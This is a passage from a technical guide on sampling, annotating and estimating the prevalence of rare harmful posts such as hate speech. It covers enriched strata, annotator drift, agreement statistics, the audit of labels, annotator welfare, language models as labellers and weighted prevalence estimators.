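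Items whose combined prediction has high confidence go straight into the training set with the large model's label. Annotators see only items from the uncertain group, starting with those for which the small model's predictions are least certain. A further adjustment changes how likely items from the smaller classes are to enter the uncertain group, depending on the size of their predicted class.

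Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduces labelling by more than 50%, but the large reductions are on images. On one text dataset of questions, the method labelled the pool with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 96.2%, compared with 95.4% for the best alternative. On new questions, it did slightly worse than the best alternative. The smallest class in that dataset was still almost 4% of the data.

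The text experiments may also understate how much a good language model can help. A small model trained only on labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a balanced accuracy of about 53% on a two-class sentiment task, where guessing gives 50%. A newer large model given a carefully written definition should do much better.

Using the large model's confident answers as training labels is risky for rare harms. If that model confidently labels coded hate as harmless, the small classifier will learn the same mistake, and no annotator will see the post. A safer approach is to have annotators label posts that the large model flags but the small classifier scores low, because at least one of the two must be wrong.

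*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) summarises a related method from Google. A language model labels a large pool, clustering finds examples where its positives and negatives overlap, and experts label only those. This focuses expert time on easily confused cases, but it can miss harmful posts that the language model labels harmless and that fall outside the overlap.

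### How to start

The first round should cover as many kinds of harm as possible, since later rounds tend to turn up the same kinds as the first. The strata from the previous section are a good basis for this round. In the running example, labelling 1,000 posts from each of the four strata would yield about 466 positives, 380 of them from the top 0.1%. If any kind of harm is missing, the researcher should add known examples from user reports or moderators' records, and mark them so they can be excluded from any estimate of prevalence.

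If no examples exist, a language model can write some. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write texts about self-harm, with templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the words it had to include. They trained the first classifier on these texts and gave them to annotators for practice. Generated texts only need to be good enough for the classifier to find real examples in the first round.

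Very small rounds waste money on scoring. At the earlier price of $28 to score 50 million posts, scoring for 25 rounds of 100 labels would cost $700. Each $28 pass would cost more than half as much as the round's labels, which come to about $51 at Rahman and colleagues' rate. With 1,000 labels per round, scoring adds only about 5% to the labelling cost. Fewer rounds also mean that annotators spend less time waiting for the model to retrain. Another option is to score a fresh random sample of 500,000 posts each round, as OpenAI did. In the running example, such a sample contains about 1,000 positives, which is enough for a round of a few hundred labels but limits how many high-scoring positives a larger round can find.

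Each round should mix the selection rules, since the experiments above give good reason not to rely on only one. A reasonable division of 1,000 labels would be 400 for posts drawn at random from the very top of the ranking, 200 for posts with calibrated scores near 0.5, 200 for posts chosen by discriminative selection within the top 10%, and 200 for the random stream. The evidence doesn't support exact proportions.

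### How large a random stream to keep

The random stream is the part of each round chosen without using the latest model. A plain random stream contains almost no positives. If it takes a tenth of the 20,000 labels, about four of its 2,000 posts will be positive.

It works better to draw the stream at random within the original strata, using the frozen scores from before the first round. With 500 labels from each stratum, the same 2,000 labels would contain about 233 positives, and every post would still have a known chance of selection. Posts that the retrained models select by rank don't have a known chance of selection, because a rule that takes the 100 highest-scoring posts gives every other post no chance.

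For a project that only needs training data, putting 10–20% of the labels in the stratified stream is probably enough. Estimating prevalence as well takes more. With 2,000 labels in that stream, the estimated number of positives (the true number is 100,000) would typically be off by about 44,000. With 10,000 labels, half the budget, the typical error falls to about 20,000.

Labelling low-scoring posts yields fewer harmful ones, and how many fewer depends on how well the model separates harmful posts from the rest. Roberts, in *Automated hate speech detection in a low-resource environment*, collected South African tweets around divisive events and labelled them in two rounds. A classifier trained on the first 4,799 tweets divided the second collection into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and Roberts sampled the two equally. In the second round, 15.7% of the high-scoring tweets and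 5.9% of the low-scoring ones were hateful.

Roberts suggests that taking only 10% of the sample from the low-scoring group could have given a much larger share of hate. If the rate of hate in each group stayed the same, the share would have risen from 10.8% to about 14.7%. That is a modest gain, and it would have meant giving up most of the protection against the first round's blind spots. Roberts also warns about these blind spots, because topics that are common in the first round are more likely to be selected in later ones. The trade-off is steeper with a stronger model. In the running example, moving 100 labels from the top stratum to the bottom one would find about 38 fewer positives.

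The running example itself stays with a single round of 5,000 labels per stratum.

### When to stop

In the employment study, Tonneau and colleagues considered the process finished when average precision, the estimated number of positives found and the variety of those positives had all shown no significant change for at least two rounds. This took 5.6 rounds on average in English and Portuguese and 4.4 in Spanish. Google's method instead tracks the agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance.

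One round without a measured improvement isn't enough evidence that the model has stopped improving. On a validation set with 100 positives, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a three-point improvement would be too small to detect.

Researchers who screen documents for medical reviews have developed more formal stopping rules. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes several that stop when reviewers have found a target share of the relevant documents, sometimes with a statistical guarantee. Such targets don't suit a training set. In the running example, 20,000 labels could cover at most a fifth of the 100,000 positives. The paper proposes stopping according to the value of the decision that the documents inform, which is easier to adapt to a classifier. Labelling would stop when the expected improvement from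 another round is worth less than the cost of its labels, about $510 for 1,000 posts at the earlier rate.

Scores can also plateau because every round returns the same kind of insult, while other kinds of hate remain undiscovered. Before stopping, the researcher should use the latest model to rank the known examples of each kind of harm again. If the examples of political hate still rank far below the cut-off, the next round should start from them or use discriminative selection, even if average precision has been flat for several rounds.

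## How enrichment changes the annotators' labels

An annotator who labels 1,000 posts from the running example will see about two harmful ones if the posts are chosen at random, and about 117 if they come from the enriched sample. The selected posts may also be harder or easier to judge than ordinary posts. Annotators may become stricter or more lenient depending on how often they see a harmful post. Agreement statistics also rise or fall with the share of harmful posts, even when the annotators' judgement stays the same.

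### Harder negatives, easier positives

Most negatives in a random sample are obviously harmless, but the high-scoring negatives in an enriched sample often aren't, because something in them resembled hate enough to raise the score. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues read the neutral tweets that the best models had scored highest. Many mentioned somebody else's hate speech, and several would have been hateful with a few letters changed. A substantial share, usually replies, might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without more context. Annotators should therefore see the post that a reply answers, if the corpus includes it.

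The labelled positives are probably easier to recognise than positives in the corpus as a whole. In the running example, 81% of them come from the top 0.1% of posts by score, which probably contains more than its share of open insults and threats. An annotator who catches nearly all of those may still miss much of the coded hate in lower-scoring posts.

Error rates measured on the enriched sample don't apply to the corpus, because the two contain different mixes of posts. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks as harmful 10% of the negatives in the top 0.1% of posts by score, 5% in the next 0.9%, 2% in the next 9% and 0.5% in the bottom 90%. That annotator has a false positive rate of 3.8% on the enriched sample and 0.7% on the corpus. Measuring error rates separately in each stratum is safer.

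### What people do when targets become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students on how people's judgements change when the thing they are looking for becomes less common. In the simplest, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, ranging from very purple to very blue. They pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%.

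| Study | Task | Participants | Share of targets | What was different | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 dots: blue or not? | 21 | 50% to 6% | – | More purple dots called blue |
| 2 | The same | 39 | 50% to 6% | Participants knew the share would fall | The same shift |
| 3 | 800 dots | 91 | 50% to 6% | Some had instructions to be consistent, and some of those could also win $10 | The same shift, smaller with the prize |
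| 4 | 800 dots | 37 | 50% to 6% | The share fell abruptly for some | The same shift |
| 5 | 1,000 dots | 22 | 6% to 50% | The share rose | Fewer dots called blue |
| 6 | 800 faces: a threat or not? | 48 | 50% to 6% | – | More neutral faces called threats |
| 7 | 240 research proposals: approve or reject? | 84 | 33% to 4% | – | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The participant counts include control groups, for whom the share stayed constant. In the dot, face and proposal experiments, the controls judged late items much as they had judged early ones. The other participants moved their boundary, mostly changing how they judged ambiguous items in the middle of the range.

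The third study tested two remedies that an annotation manager might try. One group was told to give the same answer if a dot came up again, and another was told the same and offered a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. On the main statistical measure, the gap from the control group was 22 with no instructions, 28 with instructions alone, and 15 with instructions and the bonus. So instructions with the bonus seem to have reduced the shift by about 30%, while instructions alone didn't reduce it.

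Older research found the opposite, that people tend to miss rare targets, such as guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. Their miss rate rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the contradiction to feedback. They tested 60 people online with the coloured dots and analysed results from 51. Each person did 600 trials with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 trials. Without feedback, people called more dots blue once blue dots became rare. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and sometimes rejected even the bluest ones.

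Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they press "no", suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. In a pilot, the shift towards caution was 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for the shift in the other direction.

A second experiment, with 48 participants, replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded and produced the same pattern with one exception. People who did the trials with feedback first stayed cautious when the feedback stopped, apparently because the recent training still affected them, so rare targets did not widen their definition.

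### How far this applies to harmful posts

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of harmful posts in moderators' queues and then checked their labels. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive language, lists batch effects and the order of posts among the factors it doesn't account for. The best available evidence comes from the laboratory experiments, which differ from annotation work in important ways.

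Annotators usually have written guidelines and as much time as they need to read a post, whereas the students had half a second and no definition of "blue". The study of research proposals is the closest to annotation, since it used short texts and had no time limit, but it didn't give participants a detailed rulebook either. The shift also doesn't appear in every experiment. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites experiments that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches at low prevalence when they had feedback, but showed no shift in either direction without it.

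Experienced professionals can still show biases found in laboratory studies, though. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators, like other people, rated headlines as more accurate if they had seen them before.

Enrichment seems likely to shift the labels of borderline posts somewhat, but the size of the shift is unknown. Labels for clear threats and ordinary football talk should change little. A large project can test for a shift by hiding the same 100 borderline posts in two kinds of batch, one with 40% positives and one with 2%, and randomly assigning each annotator to one kind. If the two groups label the 100 posts differently, prevalence is affecting the labels.

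Labelling the strata one after another would be the worst arrangement. An annotator who started with the top 0.1% and finished with the bottom 90% would go from 38% positives to 0.04%, a much larger drop than in any of the experiments. Without feedback, that annotator might start marking rude but harmless posts as hateful in the stratum where each label represents 9,000 posts. The reverse order could make the annotator too reluctant to mark posts as hateful by the time they reached the borderline cases.

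### Why kappa falls when nobody's judgement changes

Researchers often report agreement between two annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of posts that both annotators label the same way. Pₑ is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of positive labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

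Suppose that two annotators each have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they mark 80% of positives as positive, and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. They give a positive the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a negative the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If half the posts are positive:

- Pₒ = 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.905 = 0.7925
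- Each annotator marks 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425 of the posts as positive
- Pₑ = 0.425² + 0.575² = 0.5113
- κ = (0.7925 − 0.5113) / (1 − 0.5113) = 0.58

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Sample | Positives | Pₒ | Pₑ | Kappa | One annotator's positive labels that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 50% | 0.793 | 0.511 | 0.58 | 94% |
| Enriched (running example) | 11.7% | 0.879 | 0.762 | 0.49 | 68% |
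| Random | 0.2% | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.02 | 3% |

Raw agreement rises from 79% to 90% while kappa falls almost to zero, although the annotators are equally good in every row. The algebra shows why. If *p* is the share of positives, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the share of posts that each annotator marks as positive, kappa simplifies to

κ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / (*m*(1 − *m*))

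As *p* approaches zero, the numerator also approaches zero, but the denominator doesn't, because the annotators still wrongly mark 5% of the negatives as positive. Kappa therefore approaches zero. With no false positives, it would settle near 0.8.

The kappa of 0.02 is a bad measure of the annotators, but it does reflect how unreliable their positive labels are, since 97% of the posts that either annotator marks as harmful in the random sample are harmless. Enriching the sample raises kappa and makes the positive labels more trustworthy, but the higher kappa doesn't mean the annotators are better.

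Raw agreement can hide these problems completely. In *HateDay*, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets. Only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful on average, so three people who called every tweet neutral would have agreed 100% of the time. As a better safeguard, Tonneau and colleagues trained annotators on sets of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators, reached 0.7. They drew those posts from existing hate speech datasets, which contain far more hate than random tweets, so alpha on the main sample could easily have been lower.

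In a later paper on their dataset, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy and colleagues question whether agreement should be the goal. Annotators can agree because they share a bias, and two annotators with different standards can both be useful if each is consistent. A yes-or-no label still requires choosing one standard, so most projects should report kappa alongside the share of positives, plus each annotator's sensitivity and false positive rate by stratum.

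### Mixing the strata in every batch

In Kennedy and colleagues' study, each annotator labelled 20 new comments and six from a fixed reference set. The new comments came in five groups of four. Each group contained comments from different parts of the predicted range from supportive to hateful, so no annotator could end up with only mild comments or only violent ones. The team randomly assigned each group to four batches, which gave each comment in it four annotators.

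This design was mainly meant to link the annotators through shared comments, so that a statistical model could separate a comment's hatefulness from the strictness of the person labelling it. For two neighbouring labels *k* − 1 and *k* on a scale, the model is

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where *P*ₖ is the probability that the annotator chooses label *k*, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to score highly on that question, α is the annotator's reluctance to give high labels, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from one label to the next. If one annotator's α is lower by 1 than another's, their odds of choosing the higher label are 2.7 times as large. With 11,143 annotators, the estimates of α had a reliability of 94%.

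Mixed batches also protect against drift in the annotators' standards. In the running example, a batch of 40 posts with ten from each stratum would contain between four and five positives on average. The share of positives would stay close to 11.7% throughout, so annotators would apply roughly the same standard to every stratum. If the project also plans to label a random test sample, it should mix those posts into the same batches. Only 0.2% of the random sample is positive, so annotators who labelled it separately might apply a different standard from the one they used for the training data.

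Active learning makes it harder to keep the share of positives similar across batches, because that share changes as the model improves. Saving some high-scoring posts from a round with many positives for a later round with fewer would make the batches more even.

Annotators shouldn't see the score, the stratum or anything that reveals them, such as a file sorted by score. Someone who knows that a post scored 0.97 will find it harder to label it harmless, so the label will partly reflect the score instead of being an independent judgement.

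### Seeding posts with known labels

Each batch should include some posts whose labels experts have already settled, and the annotators shouldn't know which ones they are. Four such posts in each batch of 40 would add about 2,200 labels over the project, and an annotator who labelled 2,000 other posts would see about 220 of these posts. That is enough to estimate the annotator's sensitivity and false positive rate, and to compare both rates between the first week and the last.

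Many of the seeds should be borderline, since the experiments found the shift mainly in ambiguous items. An annotator whose boundary had moved a long way could still label every obvious slur correctly. A few extreme examples are also worth adding. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment by Levari in which extending the range of the rare category reduced or removed the shift, presumably because the ambiguous items no longer looked extreme by comparison.

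Lyu and colleagues suggest giving annotators immediate feedback on seeded cases but warn that nobody knows how occasional feedback affects judgement. If the seeds are mostly negatives, nearly all the corrections will concern false alarms, which could teach annotators to miss positives. Using equal numbers of positives and negatives should reduce this risk. Like other hand-picked examples, the seeds must not be counted in the project's estimates.

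### Extra annotators where mistakes matter most

The next table applies the two error rates from the kappa example to each stratum. In the last column, three annotators label every post independently and the majority decides. That raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.7%.

| Stratum (5,000 posts each) | Posts that one annotator marks positive | Share of those that are correct | Share correct, majority of three |
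| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom 90% | 252 | 0.6% | 5% |
| Next 9% | 273 | 9% | 43% |
| Next 0.9% | 550 | 58% | 91% |
| Top 0.1% | 1,675 | 91% | 99% |

One annotator per post is nearly enough in the top 0.1%, but in the bottom 90%, most posts that a majority of three annotators label positive are still false alarms. Each false alarm there would add 9,000 posts to the estimated number of positives. A 5% false positive rate is probably too high for such easy posts, but a rate of 0.5% would still produce about 25 false alarms and two true positives.

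Sending every positive label in the bottom two strata to an experienced reviewer would solve most of this problem. The reviewer would check about 525 posts, whereas giving all 10,000 posts two more annotators would require 20,000 extra labels. The review wouldn't catch harmful posts that the first annotator missed, but there should be only about six of these, and they matter for estimating prevalence but hardly at all for training.

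Borderline posts in the top 1% also need a second opinion, because reasonable people disagree about them. *Who and What?* points out that many posts may be seen only by annotators from majority groups, which matters for the groups that hate speech targets. When a project adds annotators to a borderline post about a minority, it should try to include someone from that minority.

If three out of four similar annotators make the same mistake about a post, a majority vote gives the post the wrong label. The figures in the table assume independent errors, so they overstate the benefit of extra annotators for posts that mislead everyone in the same way.

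### OpenAI's audit rule

When positives are rare, an auditor can't reliably check the annotators' work by relabelling a random selection of posts and counting how often the labels agree. In a random sample from the running example, an annotator who marked every post harmless would agree with a perfect auditor 99.8% of the time. In the enriched sample, they would still agree 88% of the time.

At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues instead had auditors relabel two random samples in each category: 10 texts that annotators had marked as undesired and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. The first sample was used to find false positives, and the second to find positives that the annotators had missed. The team then calculated the annotators' F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct. Separate scores for each category showed which part of the guidelines an annotator had misunderstood.

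Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 texts that the annotators marked as undesired. Of the 10 high-scoring texts, the auditor considers 7 undesired, and the annotators had marked 5 of those 7 and one of the other three. In total, the annotators have 13 correct positives, 3 false positives and 2 misses, so F1 is 26 / (26 + 3 + 2) = 0.84. Recall over all 20 texts is 13 out of 15, or 87%. This overstates recall, because the annotators marked all of the first ten texts as undesired, so those texts can't contain any misses. Recall on the second ten alone is 5 out of 7, or 71%.

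Ten texts is also a small sample. If the auditor confirms 8 of 10, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, so a single audit can reveal a serious misunderstanding but can't be used to rank annotators. The rule also can't detect positives that the annotator missed and the model scored low, though seeded examples of coded hate partly make up for this.

OpenAI's annotators and auditors discussed their disagreements in regular calibration sessions, which the team used to add examples and clearer definitions to the guidelines. The team also looked for mistakes in the finished labels by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and scoring the other half with it. Auditors checked some of the texts where the label and the prediction differed. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts with such differences. This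 is efficient, but it only corrects labels that differ from a model's predictions, so it gradually shifts the dataset towards those predictions. Relabelling a few of the other texts at the same time would show how many errors the method misses.

### Protecting the annotators

Enrichment exposes annotators to many more harmful posts. An annotator who spends 30 seconds on each post labels 960 in eight hours. About two of those would be harmful in a random sample, 112 in the enriched sample and 365 in the top 0.1%.

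Research on how harmful content affects annotators is limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at an international contractor and used clinical interviews with 45 people in the US to compare moderators with technology support workers. The researchers expected more post-traumatic stress, depression, physical symptoms and substance use among the moderators. They counted data labellers among the support workers, who don't expect to handle large amounts of graphic content every day, but annotators working on an enriched sample have a job closer to the moderators'.

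According to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), the cases that automatic filtering leaves for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing ones.

Mixed batches also spread the harmful posts across annotators. If ten annotators each get a mixed batch of 2,000 from the 20,000 posts, each reads about 233 positives. If the project hands out whole strata instead, an annotator with 2,000 posts from the top 0.1% reads 760. Removing duplicates before sampling spares annotators from reading the same threat many times. Annotators for *HateDay* knew what the work involved before they started and could stop at any time, which should be the minimum. Daily limits on high-scoring posts are easy to add if the software stores each post's stratum, which stays hidden from the annotator.

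Software can also alter the posts. Replacing the target of a hateful post with a fictional character has reduced distress in testing. People also found paraphrasing the insults helpful, but measures of their well-being didn't show the same benefit. Both methods are risky for annotation, since the label often depends on the target and the exact words. Annotators would at least need a button that shows the original.

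### Language models as annotators

At the GPT-6 Luna prices given earlier, a large language model could label the 20,000 posts for about 43 cents with short answers or $1.90 with longer ones. Three crowd workers per post would cost about $10,200. All the open-weight models that Chou and colleagues tested on Bluesky posts had a recall of at least 81%, compared with 80% for the invented annotators above, but some had a higher false positive rate (up to 9%, compared with 5%).

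The two small language models in *HateDay* had an average precision below 5% on the English sample, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues used one short prompt that didn't define hate, ran it three times per tweet, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only four possible scores, which makes it hard to rank rare positives well.

A language model that receives each post in a separate request has no memory of the previous posts, so its standard can't drift as positives become rarer. Putting 50 posts into one request to save money would give up this advantage over human annotators.

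Language models also have weaknesses as annotators. Li (2025), in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation*, argues that changing the order of the label options in a prompt can change the answer, and tests this with three sizes of Llama 3.1 on biomedical data. Newer models may be less sensitive to the order, but this is easy to check. The researcher can run each post twice, reversing the options the second time, and have a person review any post whose label changes. Models may also label a post harmful because it contains a slur when people would hesitate, for example because the writer seems to belong to the group and uses the word playfully.

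Models and people seem to find similar posts difficult. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, gave people and three leading models the same choices between pairs of posts. For all three models, the amount of reasoning predicted how long people took to decide. Long reasoning could therefore help to identify posts that need a second annotator, although Davidson didn't test whether that improves the labels. But if people and models struggle with the same posts, they may also make the same mistakes.

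The labelling model should be different from the scoring model. In the running example, a large language model has already ranked the top 30% of the corpus. If it also supplied the labels, any hate it fails to recognise would get a low rank and then a negative label, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

For now, it is probably most useful to have one person and one model label every post. If the person has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the model has 90% and 2%, they would disagree on about 1,800 of the 20,000 posts, which a second person could settle. When the person and the model both labelled a post positive, they would be right about 99% of the time. They would both miss about 47 of the 2,332 positives. These estimates again assume independent errors, so the project should have experts check a few hundred posts on which the person and the model agree,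 including some from every stratum.

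## Estimating rates in the whole corpus from an enriched sample

In the running example, 11.7% of the enriched sample is harmful, compared with 0.2% of the corpus. The corpus figure can be calculated from the sample using the sampling weights. The first calculations below assume that every label is correct.

### The weighted estimate

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if post *i* is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let πᵢ be the post's inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, adds up the sampling weights of the positives that annotators found:

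T̂ = Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the labelled posts

To see why this works, let *I*ᵢ be 1 if post *i* enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then Σ *I*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the whole corpus. Only *I*ᵢ is random, and its average over all possible samples is πᵢ. The two πᵢ cancel, so the average estimate is Σ *y*ᵢ, the true number of positives. For example, a post that appears in one sample out of 9,000 counts as 9,000 posts when it does, so on average it counts once.

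This argument holds even if the scores are poor, as long as every positive had a nonzero chance of being labelled and the researcher knows that chance. A project that labelled only the top 1% would estimate 55,000 positives on average, because the other 45,000 had no chance of being labelled.

With 5,000 labels per stratum, the running example works out like this:

| Stratum | Sampling weight | Positives found | Estimated positives | Standard error | Share of the variance |
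| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom 90% | 9,000 | 2 | 18,000 | 12,700 | 86% |
| Next 9% | 900 | 30 | 27,000 | 4,900 | 13% |
| Next 0.9% | 90 | 400 | 36,000 | 1,700 | 1.6% |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 340 | Under 0.1% |
| Total | | 2,332 | 100,000 | 13,800 | |

The standard errors come from the variance formula used earlier to allocate the labels. Dividing the totals by 50 million gives a prevalence of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.028 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.25%. The standard error would be 0.020 points with Neyman allocation and 0.032 points with a random sample of the same size.

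A second version of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known size of the corpus:

p̂ = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the running example, the weights add up to exactly 50 million, so both versions give the same answer. They differ when labels are missing. If annotators skip 3% of the posts for reasons unrelated to harm, the Horvitz–Thompson total drops to 97,000, while the normalised rate stays at 0.2%. If they skip more posts in some strata than in others, the researcher should recalculate each stratum's weight as its number of posts divided by the number of labels it received. The normalised version has a small bias because it divides one random quantity by another, but this shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

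Pinterest uses the normalised version, counting views instead of posts. Dobi and colleagues divide each sampled item's views by the probability of drawing that item. They add up the results for the violating items and divide by the sum for all sampled items. Their printed formula omits the sample size, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the sample size cancels in the ratio.

### What a poor scoring model costs

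Suppose the scores in the running example were useless, so that 0.2% of the posts in every stratum were harmful. Annotators would find about 10 positives in each. The estimate would be 90,000 + 9,000 + 900 + 100 = 100,000, which is still right on average. But the standard error would double to about 28,600 posts, or 0.057 percentage points. That is much worse than random sampling, because 90% of the estimate would come from the 10 positives with a weight of 9,000.

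Dobi and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem by keeping the labels fixed and gradually making the scores worse at separating violations from other content. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value throughout. The intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration, as the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%.

When a team replaces its scoring model, it can run the estimate with both the old and the new scores, as Pinterest does, and check that the results agree within their margins of error. A larger difference would point to a mistake in the recorded probabilities, because the model's quality should affect only the margin of error.

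### Effective sample size

Researchers often summarise the cost of unequal weights with the Kish effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

For the equal split, this is (50 million)² / (5,000 × (9,000² + 900² + 90² + 10²)), or about 6,100, which understates the precision of the 20,000 labels. A random sample of 6,100 posts would have a standard error of 0.057 points, twice the equal split's 0.028. Matching 0.028 would take about 26,400 random labels.

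The formula is inaccurate because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to harm. If the scores are useless, that assumption holds and the standard error is 0.057. In a good enriched sample, however, most of the large weights belong to posts that are almost certain to be negative, and those posts add very little error.

In Pinterest's simulation too, a larger effective sample size did not mean narrower intervals. When the sampling ignored the scores, every view had the same weight, so the effective sample size was 100% of the labels. When the chance of selection was proportional to the score, the effective sample size fell to 43%, but the intervals were 46% narrower. It rose to 49% under the severe deterioration that made the intervals 63% wider. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of positives.

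The number of positives can also be a poor guide to the estimate's error, because 1,900 of the 2,332 in the running example have a weight of only 10. The Kish formula applied to the positives alone is a better measure. It gives about 53 for the equal split, 101 for Neyman allocation and 40 for a random sample. When positives are rare, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of this number, which is 1/√53 ≈ 14% for the equal split.

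### Two positives in the bottom stratum

The two positives expected in the bottom 90% account for 18% of the estimated total and most of its variance. About one sample in seven will contain no positives from this stratum, which lowers the estimate to 82,000 if the other strata yield their expected counts. About one in 19 will contain five or more, which raises it to at least 127,000.

Finding no positives in the bottom stratum is especially dangerous because it makes the result look more precise. The stratum appears to have no variation, so the calculated standard error falls from 13,800 to 5,200. The 95% interval becomes roughly 72,000 to 92,000 and misses the true value.

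If a share *p* of the stratum's posts is harmful, the chance of finding no positives in 5,000 labels is (1 − *p*)^5,000, which is 5% when *p* is 0.06%. The stratum could therefore contain about 27,000 positives even if none appear in the sample. Moving labels there reduces this risk. With the 8,950 labels of the averaged allocation, only about one sample in 36 would contain no positives from this stratum.

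Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate intervals, doesn't help when none of the labelled posts from the bottom stratum is positive. It draws thousands of new samples from the labelled posts and measures how much the estimate varies, but none of the posts redrawn from that stratum will be positive either. Facebook had this problem with policies that only 1 to 10 posts in 100,000 violated, for which whole days could pass without a positive label. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company dealt with this by reporting an upper bound that the true prevalence should exceed only 2.5% of the time.

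Their simpler method divides the scores into *K* strata and adds 1/*K* of an imaginary positive and 1/*K* of an imaginary negative to each. A stratum with no positives in its sample then gets a small estimated rate and, more importantly, some uncertainty. If annotators found no positives in the bottom stratum of the running example, the usual calculation would give an upper bound of 92,000 and this method would give about 98,000, which is still slightly too low. Adding one whole imaginary positive and one whole imaginary negative to each stratum would raise the bound to about 112,000, which seems safer with so few strata.

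Torabi and colleagues tested their methods on real Facebook scores with simulated labels. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.03%, their upper bound was reliable from about 20,000 labels, while the bootstrap's upper bound was usually too low. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.26%, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and the bootstrap needed at least 100,000. The second policy was harder to measure because its rate of violations varied much more with the score.

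Estimates for subgroups are even less reliable. A researcher can use the same weights to estimate the rate of hate against each of six target groups. But if the sample from the bottom stratum contains only two positive posts, each attacking one group, at least four groups will have an estimated rate of zero in that stratum, which holds 90% of the corpus.

### Troll Patrol

Amnesty International and the company Element AI used this approach in 2018 to measure abuse of women on Twitter. Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*. They chose 778 women politicians and journalists in the UK and the US, who were mentioned in 14.5 million tweets during 2017. Their data supplier gave them a random sample of 10,000 of these tweets per day, minus any that had since been deleted, which left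 2.2 million.

The team drew 215,000 tweets from these in proportion to each day's volume. It then added 60,000 that a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, had flagged as abusive. Volunteers marked each tweet as abusive, problematic (hurtful or hostile, but less intense) or neither. Delisle and colleagues counted about 300,000 "no", 28,000 "problematic" and 7,000 "abusive" among the raw labels, so roughly 10% were positive.

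Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* gives a lower published estimate: 7.1% of tweets sent to the women were abusive or problematic, "or one every 30 seconds". Its figure of 1.1 million tweets is a count of mentions (867,136 of politicians and 225,766 of journalists), so a tweet naming two of the women is counted twice. The number of tweets would be closer to 1.03 million.

#### Do the weights account for the extra tweets?

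Delisle and colleagues weighted each labelled tweet according to its day and whether the classifier had flagged it. The weight is the share of all tweets that have the same day and flag status, divided by the share of labelled tweets that do. If the classifier flags 5% of tweets, the labelled set has about 10,750 flagged tweets from the representative sample plus the 60,000 extra ones. Each flagged tweet then represents about 10 tweets, and each of the 204,250 unflagged tweets represents about 67.

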